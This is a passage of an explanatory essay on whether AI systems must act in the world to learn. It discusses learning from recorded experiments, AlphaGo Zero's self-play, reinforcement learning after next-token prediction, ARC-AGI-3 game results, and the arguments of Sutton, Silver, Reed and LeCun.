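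The results don't conflict with the kitten experiment. The kittens had trouble guiding their movements by sight, the skill one would expect to suffer most from lack of practice at moving. The studies of children mainly measured reasoning and language.

The children also did much besides moving around. They chose where to look, and Hein later proposed that eye movements underlie the development of all visually guided movement. Children who could speak asked questions, and others could signal what they wanted with their eyes or a few sounds. A child who can't lift the lid of a box can still choose to find out what is inside by getting somebody else to lift it. These studies therefore test whether a learner must be able to move, not whether it must be able to act at all.

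## AI systems trained on records and on their own attempts

The developers of a large language model first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model doesn't act at this stage, but many of the people who wrote the text did. A laboratory report records what somebody changed and what happened next. A forum thread about a faulty program lists the fixes people tried before one worked.

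A reader could learn which of the two matching lamps controls the other from one sentence by someone who had switched the left lamp by hand. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about science, where the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads them.

The fourth premise therefore fails for anything people have already tested and written down. But a system that only reads can't look up the results of experiments nobody has done. It would have to do those experiments itself. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system could at least learn from records how to experiment.

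### Learning to experiment from recordings

Their simplest task uses artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The links change in every episode. In each of its first five moves, the player can set a variable and see what happens to the rest. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible. An expert program sets each variable once, works out the links and takes the best action. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the expert's moves from recordings, and the network never learned from moves of its own.

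In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them rise and fall together. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. A network that had memorised which variables matter for E would not have chosen D. The trained network experimented on the variables, found the new link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward.

A simple trick might also have worked, such as setting D to 2 again if E was highest just after the player had set D to 2. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with the expert's and with those of two such tricks and two strategies based on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's most closely.

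Another version had ten variables, and a signal showed which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when the recordings had never included that combination.

A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features was secretly the "correct" one, and the player earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. During the experiments, the player could change an object's features. If it made an object the only square one, picked it up and got a reward, the correct feature was shape. A network could learn this from recordings too, but less readily unless it also had to predict written explanations of what each experiment had shown.

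The researchers then gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. In the prompt's four worked examples, the correct feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could handle an episode in which the third feature was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

The recordings in these experiments contained many interventions and their results. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal inference, has argued that a system that only fits observed data can never get beyond correlations, which is a serious objection if nobody intervened in the events the data describe.

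A follow-up experiment showed that the trained network couldn't succeed at the test just by watching. It had to intervene to find out which variables influenced which in the new episode. None of this was hard to compute, since the worlds had only a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that watching is as good as practising, and they expect systems that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

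### Practising Go against oneself

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, is the best-known system that did better without human records. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from human games before improving through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also started from human games.

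Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day, though the human-trained network was still better at predicting what a human would play.

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to judge quickly what it had first worked out by slow calculation. Before each move in its practice games, it looked ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, using its network to choose which ones to explore. It then trained the network to predict the move that this search had ranked highest. The next search used the improved network, so it could find better moves.

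As with other simulated practice, the gain was in computation, since practising took far less of it than an exhaustive search would have. The researchers could also restart the simulator at will. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a learner can surpass human records by practising, but only in a setting where it can generate its own experience just by running a computer.

A second network could have trained on recordings of AlphaGo Zero's games and gained some of the benefit. It might still have played poorly, as the passive Atari networks did, if the recordings rarely showed how to exploit bad moves or recover from them.

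### When prediction alone is too slow

Practice can also help a language model use the text it was already trained on. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a parity task that has no noise. The model is given 50 random bits and must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Some of its training examples are short and give only the answer. Longer ones first give the running parity after each bit. For the bits 10110, a long example gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then the answer, 1.

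Each step in a long example is easy to learn, because it depends only on the previous step and one new bit. A short example requires the model to get from 50 bits to the answer in one step. Researchers believe that the number of examples neural networks need to learn this with standard training grows exponentially with the number of bits.

When a quarter of the examples were long, a small model still did no better than guessing after more than ten million examples. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers, a program checked the final bit, and training made the successful answers more likely. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent after a tiny fraction of the number of examples used in the first stage.

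The model had learned the long method during the first stage but seldom used it. When it chose each symbol at random according to its probabilities, it wrote out the working 25 per cent of the time and got the answer right. The rest of the time it guessed, so its overall accuracy was 25 + 75/2 = 62.5 per cent. In the main test, however, it had to write the most probable next symbol. After the first symbol, it assigned a probability of 60 per cent to stopping and 40 per cent to carrying on, so it always stopped.

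In the simplest reinforcement learning method tested, the model trains only on its own correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 250 are long and correct, 375 are short and happen to be correct, and 375 are wrong. Removing the wrong answers leaves 625, of which 250, or 40 per cent, are long. The model writes out its working in the main test once this share passes one third, so in this idealised calculation one round of training is enough.

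Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. If 1 per cent of the examples were long at the start, the share would rise to about 2, 4, 7, 14, 24 and then 39 per cent, passing the threshold on the sixth round. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified model can learn the task this way in polynomial time as long as the share of long examples isn't exponentially small. In the proof, the program checks all of the working, not just the final bit.

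The model gains no information from its attempts, because the training examples already contain correct answers. A program that knew the rule was some parity could find it from about 60 examples with the elimination method described earlier, so the task itself isn't computationally hard. It is hard for neural networks because of how they learn, and reinforcement learning greatly reduces the samples and computing they need.

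The model could also have succeeded without practice if a larger share of its examples had been long. When three quarters were long, prediction alone soon reached perfect accuracy. The model raised this share by practising, but a person could have done the same by deleting most of the short examples from the data.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

On harder tasks, researchers have often found that models improve more from their own attempts than from imitating worked solutions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. Training on their own attempts made models better at this changed game, while training by imitation made them worse.

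Practice gave the models examples of their own mistakes, which are rare in a collection of correct solutions. It didn't add any facts about the game, because the prompt already stated the rules. The gain therefore came mainly from the samples, and it resembles what happened when the passive Atari networks got a little experience of their own. Imitation was still useful as a first step, because it taught the models to write answers in a form a program could check.

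In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues examined why practice can help a model even when the judge that scores its attempts was itself trained on the recorded data. They point out that the attempts can't add any information that the records lack. The explanation they found most convincing is that judging a task well is simpler to learn than doing it well. Somebody might recognise a clear summary, for example, long before being able to write one. A judge can therefore be learned easily from the records and then used to guide the model's practice.

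This is a gain in computation or samples, and it is closer to the example of Monday's product than most AI experiments are, because a factor is also hard to find but easy to check. But the practice and the judging both happen inside a computer, so the learner has to make attempts but doesn't have to make them in the world.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. One way to investigate this is to let a model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90 per cent, the model has become far more reliable at something it could already do.

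Yang Yue and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt or a few, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). After longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original failed to solve no matter how many attempts it made.

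Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence for both views. They trained models to multiply five-digit numbers, with working shown in a quarter of the examples, and accuracy in the main test rose from almost zero to 100 per cent during reinforcement learning. The ability seems new if the model must always write the most probable symbol, but models that chose symbols at random according to their probabilities could get some answers right before reinforcement learning. Luck can't explain this, because the chance of guessing a ten-digit product is about one in ten billion. With seven-digit numbers and working in only 10 per cent of the examples, the models never learned the method in the first stage of training, so there was no ability for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

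They also trained one of Meta's Llama models on school mathematics problems, with the working shown in 5 per cent of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched a model trained with the working shown in every example. It then kept improving, and wrote solutions unlike those in the examples. The researchers suspect that it was using knowledge from its original training on text.

The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for an agent with limited computing power. Given unlimited attempts and somebody to check them, a model that gives every possible text at least a tiny probability can solve any problem with a written answer, but only in the sense that anyone can factor a 2,048-bit number by guessing. Raising a success rate from one in a trillion to one in ten makes an infeasible task feasible, which for a real agent is a new ability. A further increase to nine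 in ten is useful but much less important.

### Games that a player has to explore

In all these training tasks, the problem came with its rules. ARC-AGI-3, released by ARC Prize in March 2026, tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is.

The benchmark introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rewards players who need little experience. Its scoring counts every action a player takes when first meeting a game, including those taken only to explore. The player scores between 0 and 115 per cent on each level, depending on how its action count compares with a human baseline. The total score is an average across games and can't exceed 100 per cent.

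Humans can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but the best AI model when the benchmark was released scored about half a per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

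| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra could act on the games in both cases, but the cases differed in how well it could keep and reuse what it had worked out. In the games it solved both ways, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (pieces of text) with the Provider Adapter harness. An agent can therefore be able to act and still do badly because it loses track of what it has learned from its actions.

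ARC Prize measured the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Before the release, its researchers expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

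The system used fewer actions because it thought about the games between moves. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand. One note recorded that on turn 5 it was at position (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols. A fourth compared the system's predictions with what it saw.

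Astra could learn how the guards moved only by playing, because that information wasn't available anywhere else. Once it had learned the rule they followed, it could plan a route on its own, much as AlphaGo Zero could practise once it had the rules of Go. Nothing in the results suggests that playing also made a hard computation easy.

The information could also come from another player. Ashpreet Bedi, whose company makes software for AI agents, built a system in which agents write manuals for the games they have played. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026), he reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels in the 25 public games. An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash then used these manuals and scored 96.42. This second agent still had to play, but another agent had already done much of the exploring.

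Bedi's scores are for public games, which anyone can study in advance, whereas Astra's official results come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. He says an official scorecard confirms the perfect score, but *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that ARC Prize generally can't verify results on public games. To measure how much the manuals helped, one would have to compare the same model with and without them.

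We can't tell from Astra's success how much of it came from training on recorded text and how much from practice. Companies generally train their leading models on recorded text and then by reinforcement learning, and Astra could have learned to explore in either stage. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a much simpler system can learn to experiment from recordings. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other given enough extra recorded data to make up for the lack of practice.

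The games also have fixed goals, and an action in them always has the same result, so a player doesn't have to decide what is worth doing or deal with chance. ARC Prize says they therefore don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### The "era of experience"

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, have argued that AI must now move beyond human records. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* criticizes training on human data because high-quality text is running out and some discoveries lie beyond what people have worked out so far. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continually from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rates, exam results or carbon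 dioxide levels.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It learned briefly from human proofs and then generated over 100 million further proof steps by exploring on its own. Another is a health assistant that would study a person's sleep and adjust its advice.

These examples support the argument in different ways. AlphaProof's practice, like self-play in Go, was a way of using computing power, since a proof follows from its axioms. The health assistant, by contrast, lacks information, because no book records how this person's sleep responds to giving up coffee. It would also learn very slowly. If it changed one habit a month, it would get twelve results a year, while a proof checker can return millions.

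The most serious reply is that learning from attempts can struggle when there is no quick and reliable way to check them. The Decoder notes that reinforcement learning has had trouble generalising beyond board games and certain kinds of mathematics, especially to problems without a clear right answer. Models trained to reason have become much better at mathematics but not necessarily at creative tasks or recalling facts. Silver and Sutton hope that measured signals, such as heart rate, will fill this gap, but heart rate is only a rough guide to whether advice was good.

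Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, which is another objection to the claim that imitation limits a system to human ability.

### Whether a simulation can replace the world

If human text is running out, companies could train systems on synthetic data, which other programs generate. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have founded the company Oak Lab, rejected this idea in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". They base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulation of it.

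Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out how such flight is possible before anyone could generate useful practice data for the drone. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for the experts. Sutton added that no program can simulate the wear in a particular robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

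Most of the hypothesis is about missing information, but part of it is about limited computing. Because an agent is much smaller than its world, it can store only a rough approximation of that world. Sutton argues that the agent should keep adjusting this approximation to fit whatever part of the world it is in. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power could keep a detailed model of everything it had seen and would have less need to adjust. These limits give real agents a reason to keep learning, but they don't show that an agent must act, because an observer that somebody else carried from place to place could make the same adjustments.

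Sonya Huang, who interviewed them, pointed out that many of the newest self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to build these simulators and correct them whenever they are wrong. He sees value in simulation as long as the agent learns its own simulator from experience and keeps fixing it. His answer is reasonable, but it implies that much of the practice can take place inside a computer.

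Sutton also objects that a language model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, never change while people are using it. He therefore doubts that such a model can have PhD-level expertise. Astra's results are good evidence against the stronger claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn from experience at all. Neither harness retrained Astra between moves, and it mastered unfamiliar games by keeping notes and reasoning about them. The results don't show whether notes would be enough for years of experience in a much bigger world.

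*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a related argument to the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves inside a data centre. It argues that they would become very good at AI research without becoming superintelligent in general, because they couldn't practise most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A system that could judge itself only by its own tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the abilities they were meant to measure.

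Reed thinks it would be hard to train a model to program if the internet had never existed, and that most work is in this position now. Code is both the product of programming and a record of it, but a president's biography describes a political career without containing the thousands of decisions it took. Even programming can be hard to grade automatically. Reed says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test.

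He answers two obvious replies. Learning to need less data doesn't help a system if the relevant data don't exist. Simulations don't help either, because nobody can simulate a market whose customers haven't yet revealed what they want. If a company invents a new kind of lamp, for example, there may be no record of how many people would pay £40 for it until somebody offers it for sale.

These facts are missing from the data, but they don't have to come from the AI system's own actions. A lamp manufacturer could try several prices and sell records of the results. Reed himself expects companies and countries that hold such records to gain power, which suggests that AI systems could get much of the experience they need from data.

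A more damaging objection is that the system could leave the data centre without knowing everything, as long as it learned very quickly afterwards. Reed replies that nobody can design an excellent learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This reply is less convincing now that Astra has learned games it hadn't seen before in fewer actions than most people need. Markets differ from made-up games, and customers take longer to respond than a game does. But a system that can learn efficiently in new situations may need only a short period of real experience, rather than the long and expensive deployment that Reed predicts.

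### Leaving out what nobody can predict

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that current language models are inadequate. His explanation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) has more to do with computation, and he doesn't blame a lack of action. A language model can give a probability to each possible next word because the number of words is limited. No system can do the same for each possible next frame of a video, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

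LeCun's solution is to train a system to find an abstract description of what it sees and predict only that description. The description should leave out details that nobody can predict. Physicists do this when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignore the movements of individual molecules.

He also gives an example from astronomy. Some planets appear to move backwards across the sky for a while, and their paths as seen from Earth are complicated to describe. The paths become easy to understand once one assumes that Earth and the other planets all circle the Sun. For instance, Earth overtakes Mars about every 26 months, and Mars then appears to move backwards, like a slower car seen from a faster one. Astronomers made this computation easier by describing their observations differently, without acting on the planets.

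In LeCun's plan, systems would learn a world model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. Before acting, an agent could use this model to predict the results of different sequences of actions and choose one that leads to its goal. To learn what actions do, it needs data that include actions and their results, but recordings of other agents can provide these, as they did for Lampinen and colleagues.

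LeCun says that a pure language model can't plan in this way because it doesn't search through possible actions. The best reply is that leading systems now do search. Astra, for example, built models of its games, predicted what would happen and searched for good plans. LeCun accepts that some systems based on language models search, but he no longer counts them as pure language models, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about what that term covers.

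His point about video is harder to answer with these results. In a turn-based game with fixed rules, a few lines of code can describe everything that matters, and Astra could check its description after every move. A robot folding a towel would first have to work out which of the many wrinkles it could safely ignore.
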